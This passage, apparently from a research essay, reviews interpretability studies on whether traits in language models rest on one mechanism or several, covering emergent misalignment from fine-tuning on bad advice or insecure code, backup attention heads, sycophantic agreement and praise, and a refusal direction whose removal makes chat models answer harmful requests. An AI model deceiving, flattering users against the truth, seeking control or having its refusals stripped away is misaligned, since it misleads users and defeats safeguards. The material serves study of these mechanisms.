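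So far, the evidence for convergence is good for models that start from the same weights and learn from bad advice in conversational form, but weak for models whose training data differ in format. Comparing different original models is harder, because the fifth head in one model has no special relation to the fifth head in another.

### One kind of misalignment or several?

Two studies from the second half of 2026 give reasons to question whether the misaligned models share a trait, as assumed so far. The first shows that the effect depends heavily on details of training.

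Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one model in alternating phases on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to remove the misalignment, which didn't come back when the risky training resumed. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, risky training made the model misaligned again.

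Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change in behaviour. Turner and colleagues had reported that an adapter's weights turn sharply in a new direction around the time misalignment appears. Rao and colleagues saw a sharp turn during the first phase of risky training, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and it didn't recur in later phases. They don't dispute that emergent misalignment exists, but their results suggest that some of its supposed internal signs are specific to a particular training run, and so are poor evidence about the basis of the trait.

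Domingues and colleagues raise a more direct difficulty. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested the 104 results for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and abuse. For each kind, they compared the rate *r* before fine-tuning with the rate *r*′ afterwards, using the measure

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

The score is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the model has become as bad as it could be. It excludes questions on the subject of the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model fine-tuned on medical data would not count as a general change.

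The usual measure, the rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions, correlated well with how much a model had changed overall (rank correlation 0.84) but was a poor indicator of which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, four times what chance variation in the test questions would produce. The large differences were most often in deception. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tunes on insecure code scored zero on those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18.

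These results are limited because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data only once and used language models to mark the answers. Some apparent misbehaviour could also be lost competence, since a model that has forgotten a fact may seem to be making things up. Ministral-3-14B, on average the most misaligned of the eight models, also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability. Still, differences this large make it doubtful that models with equal scores on eight questions have the same trait.

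Under Ward and colleagues' definition of a trait, two models can share the trait of giving misaligned answers to eight questions but differ in almost every more specific way. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tended to make directly harmful recommendations. These two groups of models seem the most likely to have different bases, but they may also have different traits, in which case they are not an example of one trait with two bases.

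Two models would be a real counterpart to the wine glass and the eggshell if they behaved badly in the same ways and to the same extent but for different internal reasons. Five of the fine-tunes with the highest rates of misaligned answers, between 45% and 48%, have largely overlapping profiles across the eight behaviours. They are a natural place to look for such a pair, though their profiles may be similar only because models this misaligned have less room to differ.

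## Do networks hold several mechanisms for one simple task?

To find out whether a model has several mechanisms for one ability, researchers have to look inside a single set of weights, because comparing two models reveals little about this. The mechanisms are clearest in simple tasks, such as completing a sentence or adding two numbers, because the right answer is definite and researchers already know what many of the parts do.

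### Finding the right name

GPT-2 small can also do the name task from the Pythia experiments, continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of the work to 26 attention heads, which carry out the task roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", several heads register that the name has occurred before, and where. Some attend directly to the first "John". Others attend to the word after it, which earlier heads have marked as following that name.
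2. At the end of the sentence, four heads pick up this signal and turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. Three name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two more heads counteract the others by lowering the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

They measured performance by the margin between the two names' scores. The average margin was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (*e*³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35). They disabled all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated people. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads in the last three layers now contributed much more to the right answer, and Wang and colleagues named the eight most influential ones "backup name movers".

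*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same response more closely. In its version of the task, disabling the name movers reduced the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads were therefore already contributing in the intact model. Disabling the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The ratio would be 1 in a circuit that only summed the heads' contributions. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) found a similar pattern using a single sentence template.

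To check whether the backup heads' response mattered, Gong and colleagues disabled the name movers but held the backup heads at their usual outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7. The response therefore helps to preserve the answer, but the model would still favour "Mary" without it.

### Does a backup switch on?

The backup heads might switch on when the name movers' signal disappears, or they might always respond to how strong that signal is. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by weakening the signal from two of the name movers in stages. On their scale, the strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the two heads give no information about which name is right, and −1 when they favour the wrong name. If a later head worked like a switch, its contribution *E* would stay flat until λ fell below some level. Instead, the contributions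 of most later heads were close to a straight line,

*E* = *c* + γλ,

where γ is fixed for each head and *c* is its contribution when λ is 0.

Seven of the ten heads in later layers fitted this pattern, and γ was negative for all seven, so each contributes more as the name movers contribute less. The results are evidence against an abrupt switch, but the tested strengths are too close together to rule out a gentle curve. Two of the backup heads barely responded, perhaps because Ahmad and colleagues did not intervene on the third name mover.

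One of the two heads that lower the right name's score had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, which was more than twice as large as the other nine slopes added together. This head lowers the score of whatever the model is about to predict, so when the name movers stop promoting "Mary", it stops suppressing "Mary". Much of the apparent repair therefore comes from reduced suppression, which doesn't require a second mechanism for finding the name.

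*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both effects in Pythia-410M. The backup response grew and the suppression fell almost to zero as the experimenters disabled, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve earlier text. Cutting only the direct input from those heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so at least part of the signal must travel by other routes.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that disabling a component causes nothing new to happen, because the later heads are responding as they always do. This seems right about when those heads contribute more, but it doesn't address what they contribute. A head that copies "Mary" is still another way of getting "Mary" to the output, whether its response is gradual or sudden.

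### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one part of a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, other parts compensated. They named the effect after the Hydra of Greek myth, which grew new heads when one was cut off. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers compared two quantities for each layer. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score falls when researchers replace the layer's output with outputs from other prompts and let the change affect later layers. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

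This happened partly because a later attention layer contributed more. In one example, replacing the output of layer 18 made layer 20 more important. It also happened because late layers without attention heads, which ordinarily lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost score at the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest.

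These responses differ greatly as evidence of how many mechanisms there are. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a word's score and a later layer always subtracts 70% of whatever the earlier one added. Together they add 0.3, so removing the earlier layer lowers the score by only 0.3. A researcher would record 70% compensation, although no other layer had taken over the first one's work. McGrath and colleagues found that when they replaced the output of layer 23, almost all the response came from this kind of subtraction. Only a larger contribution from another attention layer suggests a second route to the answer, and they did not establish whether that layer also supplies the other information the missing layer would have provided.

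Subtraction of this kind seems to be common in ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The size of the correction depends on how much the previous layer contributed, so removing a layer also removes what the next layer would have corrected. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

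Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that compensation also occurs when researchers disable single attention heads on ordinary text, across several model families and sizes. They found another cause that requires no second mechanism. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Disabling a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else in the stream slightly larger.

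For example, suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5, and that disabling the head scales up the remainder by 2%. The new score is

(10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69,

so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of the compensation they measured. It explains less of the behaviour of GPT-2's backup heads. When Gong and colleagues prevented the rescaling, those heads kept about 80% of the growth in their importance.

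Rushing and Nanda also found that compensation varied widely from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They doubted that it had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues think that it does, and that some of the variation comes from the experiments, because standard ways of disabling a component disturb some prompts much more than others. Replacing one name mover's output with its average pushed its signal outside the normal range for 40% of their pairs of sentences, compared with 8% for another name mover. But besides the name task they tested only true-or-false questions, so their results don't establish a single explanation for all compensation.

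The cause of the second route is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness.

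### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run at the same time:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the problem as adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at "near 92".
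- The other path works out the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum ends in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. If the model combines the paths this way, its answer will still be correct when the estimate is off by up to four. But if the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too low.

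An experiment on a different kind of text supports the idea that the model computes the last digit on a separate path. The model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and could find the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959. It predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the internal features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with those for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", only the last digit of the prediction changed, making it 1998.

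When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of its mechanism. The researchers' explanation also has limits, because they traced the paths in a simplified copy of the model, and their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

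Other models also seem to divide addition into parts, though perhaps different ones. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in a wide range of models, and altering the units group changed only the units digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation, much like the Clock algorithm. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that computes several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the sum's remainders after division by 5 and by 10, which are both 4. These accounts may be compatible, since a number's last digit is its remainder after division by 10, and rotation around a circle is one way to compute a remainder.

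Claude's two paths are an example of partial plural realisation, like the fuel and flint of the cigarette lighter. One path gives "ends in 5", which also fits 85 and 105, and the other gives "near 92", which also fits 91 and 94. Given the question, neither path alone is enough to produce "95", so by the 1982 definition the basis is the pair. If the disposition is only to get the last digit right, the last-digit path may be the whole basis.

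The same model contains a better candidate for whole plural realisation. It completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", partly by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and partly by a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento". The shortcut was too weak to override the longer path when that path led to a different city. A fairer test of whether the shortcut suffices would be to disable the longer path, and the model might then still answer "Austin".

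### Degeneracy in biology

In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described *degeneracy* in biology as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same output, according to *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology*. Cells, for example, can get energy from glucose by more than one chemical route, with different by-products. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, contrasts degeneracy with redundancy in the engineer's sense. A boat with sails and oars has degeneracy, while a boat with two identical engines has redundancy.

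GPT-2 small seems to have both duplicate mechanisms and different mechanisms that do the same job. Four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers, so they are like duplicates. The others behave differently in the intact model. For example, two attend to both names equally, and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. The heads that detect the repeated "John" are a clearer case of different mechanisms, because some find the earlier "John" directly and others find it through the word that came next.

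But the biological term "degeneracy" covers more than plural realisation. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* illustrates it with Eve Marder's work on small neural circuits, in which two simulated networks with different properties produce the same rhythm. This is distinct realisation, as in the wine glass and the eggshell. Sails and oars can each move a boat, but calling them degenerate doesn't settle whether unused oars are part of the basis of the boat's present ability to move.

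### Is an idle backup a basis?

Prior and colleagues required a basis to be *operative*, meaning that it has to bring about the manifestation as well as be sufficient for it. The natural reading is that the basis would bring about the manifestation if the stimulus occurred. They can't have meant that it must already be doing so, because the bonding in an unstruck glass isn't breaking anything.

A completely idle backup, like part B of the backup circuit described earlier, fails this test because the main mechanism produces the answer. It also fails Lewis's test, because it would not help cause the response even if the model kept it throughout. Similarly, when somebody turns on a hospital lamp on an ordinary day, the standby generator plays no part in lighting it. The generator is the basis of a different disposition, which is to keep the lamps on during a power cut.

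But masked bases, such as the bonding of the glass in the well-stuffed box, are not operative either, and a main mechanism that suppresses a backup masks it in much the same way. The packing prevents the breaking, whereas the main mechanism produces the answer itself, but this difference does not seem to rule out the backup as a base. Suppose a vial contains a fast poison and a slow one. The fast poison kills ordinary drinkers before the slow one can act, yet the slow poison still seems to be one of the things that make the vial deadly, since it would kill anyone resistant to the fast one.

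The vial example depends on "deadly" covering resistant drinkers as well as ordinary ones. So an idle backup should count as a basis if the disposition covers circumstances in which the main mechanism fails and the backup takes over. If some ordinary prompts disable the main mechanism, the backup is a basis of the model's ability in the full sense, and the realisation is disjunctive. If only a researcher's intervention can disable it, the backup is a basis of what the *damaged* model would do. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour may care more about that disposition, but it isn't the one the model shows in use.

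GPT-2's backup heads don't raise the problem in this pure form, because they already contribute when the model is intact. They are like a generator that always supplies some power, and supplies three times as much when the mains fails. They are therefore at least part of the basis of the intact model's preference for "Mary".

Whether they are a whole basis depends on how strong a preference we mean. No part of the network without the name movers has been enough to produce the full margin of 2.57, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John". The rest of the network is enough for the weaker disposition to prefer the right name, since the margin without the name movers is 2.29, which still makes "Mary" about 10 times as likely. But the rest of the network includes much more than the backup heads. The 2.29 margin also depends on the suppressing heads having a weaker effect, and probably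 on the same earlier heads that steer the name movers away from "John". Name completion therefore looks like one mechanism that branches near its end, and the branches' functions overlap too much for them to be a main mechanism and a spare.

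## Does sycophancy in one model rest on one mechanism or several?

Sycophancy covers much more varied behaviour than the narrow task of choosing the right name. A model may accept a user's false claim, drop a correct answer when the user expresses doubt, or call a dull question brilliant. This variety makes it more plausible that several mechanisms are involved, but less clear that sycophancy is one trait.

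Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, define sycophancy in a way that covers all three cases. A response is sycophantic if it moves towards a cue from the user (such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves) and becomes less truthful, critical or independent as a result. Warmth or agreement alone is not enough. The paper also lists four "mechanisms" of sycophancy: agreeing outright, building on a false premise, praising or reassuring too much, and changing position under pressure. These are kinds of response, not sets of parts in a network, so the list doesn't establish how many mechanisms in the network produce sycophancy.

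### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. In false agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim although it can answer correctly. In true agreement, it repeats a correct claim. In praise, it flatters the user, whatever the user has claimed. In a typical prompt, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. Some prompts introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling such a question brilliant would clearly be excessive. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions on which the model strongly preferred the right answer and gave it in at least 80% of 50 samples.

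They built nine datasets of sums and simple facts and computed a direction for each behaviour from the activations at the end of the responses. In their main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of the other two was below 0.2 in every layer. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, showed the same pattern.

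The researchers then steered three models with these directions, one layer at a time. They subtracted the direction for true agreement, because the models already agreed with every true claim. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour over all layers, in percentage points. The largest average change in another behaviour is in brackets.

| Model | False agreement | True agreement | Praise |
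|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These results look like evidence of three mechanisms, but true and false agreement could share one. Suppose that the activations record separately whether the model is agreeing with the user (a vector *A*) and whether its answer is correct (a vector *T*, at right angles to *A*). False agreement then lies along *A* − *T* and true agreement along *A* + *T*. The cosine between them is

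(|*A*|² − |*T*|²) / (|*A*|² + |*T*|²).

This is close to 1 if *T* is very short, as it might be in the early layers. It is 0.07 if *T* is 93% as long as *A*, although both behaviours contain the same *A*.

Steering would also look selective in this case. Adding *A* − *T* makes the model more likely both to agree and to make errors. Both effects make it more likely to repeat a user's false claim, but they work against each other when the claim is true, so true agreement changes little. Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered after removing the directions of the other two behaviours, and the effects stayed selective. But *A* − *T* and *A* + *T* are almost at right angles when *A* and *T* have similar lengths, so removing one leaves the other nearly intact. True agreement is not sycophancy, so comparing the two matters mainly to someone who wants to remove sycophancy without making a model contradict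 users who are right.

The separation of praise from agreement is clearer, though it also has weaknesses. The researchers themselves added the praise to the responses, so the activations at the end may reflect the presence of praise in the text rather than whatever would make a model write it. To measure the effect of steering, they had the model complete the phrase "you are" with an adjective and a classifier score the result. This shows that the direction affects which adjective the model picks, but not when the model would flatter somebody unprompted.

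The effects were also much smaller on harder questions. On a set of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering eight times as strongly as before raised this only to 52.7% or lowered it only to 45.3%. In longer conversations, the false-agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns sooner, and the true-agreement direction 0.02 turns sooner. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

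Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" in general with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues reply that a direction computed from examples of several behaviours will overlap with the direction for each one, so steering with it can change several behaviours at once.

Agreement and praise may have separate mechanisms, but they count as one trait only if we describe both as telling users what they want to hear. A model can call a question brilliant and then correct the user, just as some people give compliments freely but never change their minds. The experiments are better evidence that "sycophancy" names two traits than that one trait has two mechanisms.

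### How a stated opinion changes the answer

False agreement alone is a better place to look for two mechanisms, because the behavior stays roughly the same. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied it in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

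Their method was activation patching. They ran the model on the plain question and saved its activations. Then they ran it on the version with the opinion and replaced the activations of one part with the saved ones. If the right answer came back, that part had been carrying the influence of the opinion. Let Δ be the right answer's score minus the score of the answer the user named. The recovery is

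(Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion),

which is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the original preference. If Δ is 4 for the plain question, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or one half.

Parts that only produce the answer would also pass this test, so Chen and colleagues made a third version of each question, with no opinion but with two labels swapped. The correct choice might move from D to B, for example. Patching the last position in the text from the plain version into this one had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model selects an answer. Patching into the version with the opinion began to have an effect at about layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the answer does.

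Two groups of attention heads correspond to these stages. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both comparisons, and the sizes of their effects correlated at 0.85 between the two. Chen and colleagues call the most important of these "answer-retrieval heads". A small group of earlier heads, which they call "opinion heads", mattered mainly when the user had stated an opinion.

Restoring the outputs of the four most important opinion heads reduced false agreement in Llama from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers had kept only questions on which the model gave in. The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where restoring ten of them reduced the rate to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively. Ablating a single opinion head raised accuracy on questions with a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points in Llama, but by no more than 18 in the other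 two models. It lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most 6 points in all three models.

The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. When the researchers copied an opinion head's output from one question into an unrelated one, the probability of the first question's wrong answer rose only about a fifth as much as when they copied an answer-retrieval head's output. A later part of the model has to look up what the pointer refers to, so the opinion heads and the answer-retrieval heads are probably two stages of one mechanism.

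Chen and colleagues then varied how the user exerted influence and checked whether the same early heads mattered. The first three rows of the table compare each variation with the original format, and the last row compares bare doubt with an opinion stated in a second turn.

| What the user does | Correlation between heads' effects | Heads in both top tens |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open-ended question | 0.85 | 8 |
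| Names a wrong answer in a second turn, after the model has answered correctly | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong answer without using any of its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Asks only "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three rows are good evidence that one mechanism handles stated opinions in many forms. Much of this mechanism seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in the versions of Llama with and without that training. The training left the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged but more than doubled the average effect of the top early heads.

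### Doubt without an alternative answer

In the last row, the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the model has to find another answer by itself. Some of the heads that helped change the answer here helped preserve the correct answer when the user named an alternative. Several of them also carried information about which answer was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that these pushback heads work by suppressing the model's original answer.

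The two sets of ten heads have four in common. Two random sets of ten would share only about 0.2 heads on average, since Llama has 544 heads in the layers Chen and colleagues compared. Some of this overlap may come from the wording, because both messages began with "I don't think that's right". The evidence for the pushback heads is also thinner. Chen and colleagues ablated the opinion heads as a group but only patched the pushback heads one at a time, so we don't know how much of the model's response to doubt depends on the pushback heads.

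It is also unknown whether the two routes lead to the same answer-retrieval heads. Chen and colleagues compared only early heads in the pushback experiment and did not report which later heads produced the revised answer. The routes likely share a final stage, because the answer-retrieval heads do the same job whether or not the user has stated an opinion. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) supports this. In its experiments on persuasive messages, late heads copied whichever option they attended to, and persuasion worked mainly by changing where they attended. Patching the answer-retrieval heads while a model responds to bare doubt would test this directly.

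Two studies of opinions from experts also place the decisive change late in the network, although their results differ on whether expertise matters. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found that three models lost their representation of the correct answer to medical questions at a late layer, and lost more of it when the wrong hint came from someone of higher status. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found that stated opinions suppressed learned knowledge in the later layers, but a user's claimed expertise made no consistent difference and the models did not represent it internally. Neither study tested bare doubt.

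The models also differ in how often doubt changes their answers. Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on only 0.8%. Mistral showed the same division between early heads as Llama, but Gemma gave in on just 12 questions, too few for the researchers to study its heads. Gemma was sycophantic about stated opinions, so a model can defer to opinions while hardly ever giving in to doubt.

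Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar split in the behaviour of eleven commercial models. They asked each model whether the action in each of 240 moral scenarios was wrong, then either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the judgement without offering another. They measured how much more often each model changed its judgement than in a control without the user's remark. The models ranked similarly across different ways of stating an opinion (average correlation 0.82) and across different ways of disputing the judgement (0.88), but the average correlation between the two kinds of remark was −0.01. For example, GPT-5 mini changed its judgement 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge.

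If a single mechanism produced both responses, and models differed mainly in its strength, these rankings should have agreed. They were independent, which favours two mechanisms. This evidence is only indirect, though, because some of the difference between the rankings depends on how the experimenters asked for the answer. The rankings were closer when the models had to answer yes or no.

Attempts to locate the response to doubt more precisely have had mixed results. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found a few heads in the middle layers of two small models that attended strongly to the user's expression of doubt. Steering such heads reduced the share of correct answers that a Llama model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, but the share for a Gemma model fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%.

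Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, tested eight models for a direction that would predict whether the model was about to give in. They found no usable direction in the models with fewer than 7 billion weights, and a search of individual heads did not reproduce the earlier result. The two teams built their examples differently and read the activations at different points, which may explain the disagreement.

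Aamir and Bin Adil also removed the directions they had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, where Chen and colleagues had found the pushback heads, it made no detectable difference. The rest of the behaviour might come from a second mechanism, or from a single mechanism that one direction describes poorly.

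### Heads that resist agreement

A component of a model can affect sycophancy without being part of the mechanism that produces it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads of twelve models by how strongly they responded to whether a user's stated belief was true, and separately by how strongly they responded to whether an isolated statement was true. In the median model, 67% of the top heads in one ranking were also top heads in the other. Setting the shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised false agreement from 28% to 81% but hardly changed accuracy at judging isolated statements (69% before and 70% after).

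Pandey concludes that the heads that detect a falsehood also drive agreement with it. The result for Gemma suggests otherwise. If removing some heads makes a model much more sycophantic, those heads were masking its sycophancy, just as internal supports keep McKitrick's glass from breaking. Chen and colleagues also object that Pandey found the heads by comparing true with false opinions, so the heads probably reflect whether an opinion is true, not whether the user holds it. If so, the two studies are compatible, with opinion heads promoting the user's answer and other heads counteracting it when it is false.

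Training can reduce sycophancy while leaving much of its basis in place. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B agreed with false beliefs 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B, which began from the same base weights. But when Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from the activations, false agreement rose by 27 percentage points in the newer model and by only 10.5 in the older one. The newer model could evidently still be sycophantic when something disrupted whatever was suppressing it.

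Pandey also looked at agreement on contested questions with no correct answer. Many of the same heads responded, but along a direction almost at right angles to the one for factual errors, and setting these heads to zero had small and inconsistent effects. Agreement about opinions may therefore work differently from agreement about facts. But the model gives up a correct answer only when it agrees with a factual error, so these may again be two dispositions.

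### Three motives for agreeing

People can agree with someone out of warmth, a desire for approval, or fear of an argument. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) looked for counterparts of these motives in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and told the model to respond as a character with one of the three motives or as a neutral character. In one situation, a doctor praises a patient who has private doubts about her treatment.

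The three sycophantic characters gave similar replies. A second language model had to identify which of five instructions had produced each reply, the fifth being to avoid sycophancy. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but only 18.7% of the time for the conflict-avoiding character. Jain and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations. From layer 14 onwards, the probes identified the character perfectly.

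Similar replies with clearly different activations don't by themselves show that the trait rests on more than one mechanism, because the activations depend on the whole prompt, including the description of the character. One description mentions "emotional connection", another "social standing" and the third "social backlash". A probe could tell the activations apart by these differences even if the same mechanism produced all the replies. Also, a model that flatters because it has been told to play a flatterer mainly shows a tendency to follow instructions.

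To meet the first objection, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 new scenarios with no character description and trained fresh probes on them. The probes distinguished the three motives with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each motive had its own kind of scenario: a vulnerable person wanting reassurance, a chance of promotion, or somebody threatening to be angry. A probe could learn to recognise vulnerability, promotion and anger without detecting anything about how the model would respond. The researchers compared the probes with ones trained on shuffled labels, which rules out luck but not this explanation.

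Probes trained on the original prompts also worked to some extent on the new scenarios. After an adjustment for the general effect of the character descriptions, they were right 58.3% of the time at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This is the best evidence that the probes detect more than particular wording. But the prompts and scenarios also share subjects. The approval-seeking character wants "recognition, approval, belonging, or opportunity", and the matching scenarios offer recognition, promotion or belonging. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may reflect regularities in the text of the situations. A better check would keep the situation and the prompt's wording the same and compare occasions when the model happened to respond differently.

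The paper describes the mechanisms inconsistently. Its abstract says that the three modes "rely on distinct attention circuitry", but its fourth finding is that they run on "a largely shared set of attention heads". The detailed results support the second description. Of the 96 heads the researchers ablated, 26 affected the warm character substantially more than the other two, and none was selective for either of the others. Ablating the ten most important heads together caused less than 5% as much disruption as removing a whole layer's output.

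Experiments with directions gave no stronger evidence of separate mechanisms. Adding a few directions to the neutral character's activations reproduced, on average, 98% of the shift towards the approval-seeking character, 86% of the shift towards the warm one and 40% of the shift towards the conflict-avoiding one. The last two averages are unreliable because the results varied enormously between situations. Removing the directions from the sycophantic characters' activations had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's output. The directions can therefore push the model towards a style of reply, but the model doesn't depend on them to produce that style.

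### Whole, partial or disjunctive?

The table classifies each proposed set of bases by the evidence so far.

| Proposed bases | Classification |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms for agreement and praise (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | None if these are two traits; disjunctive if both count as telling users what they want to hear |
| Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads (Chen and colleagues) | Partial, as two stages of one mechanism |
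| The routes for stated opinions and for bare doubt (Chen and colleagues) | Probably disjunctive |
| Heads that respond to falsehood (Pandey) | None, because they mask the trait |
| The direction for giving in to doubt (Aamir and Bin Adil) | At most partial |
| Three motives for agreeing (Jain and colleagues) | None so far |

The two routes that Chen and colleagues found are the strongest candidate for two bases of one trait. On both routes, the model gives up a correct answer because of what the user says, without any new evidence. The routes could share a final stage and still be two bases, since bases can share parts, as the fibres and gaps of Mackie's cloth do. A shared final stage might even be a reason to treat the two routes as bases of one trait.

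The classification still depends on how we describe the behaviour. Li and colleagues list the two cases as different kinds of sycophancy, because in one the model adopts the user's answer and in the other it abandons its own. Someone who also distinguishes dispositions by their stimulus will count two dispositions here, each with one basis.

Whole plural realisation would require each route to be enough on its own for the same message. The natural test is a message that both expresses doubt and names a wrong answer. With such messages, some of the pushback heads helped preserve the correct answer, so those heads were not a backup mechanism for agreeing with the user.

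## Does refusal rest on one mechanism or several?

Researchers have claimed a single basis for refusal more explicitly than for any other trait. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction in each of 13 chat models that they called necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the benefits of yoga.

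Later studies found more directions. The number of directions doesn't settle how many mechanisms there are, because two mechanisms can act through the same direction, and a single mechanism can respond to several. But some of these studies also tested how the directions affect one another.

### Concept cones

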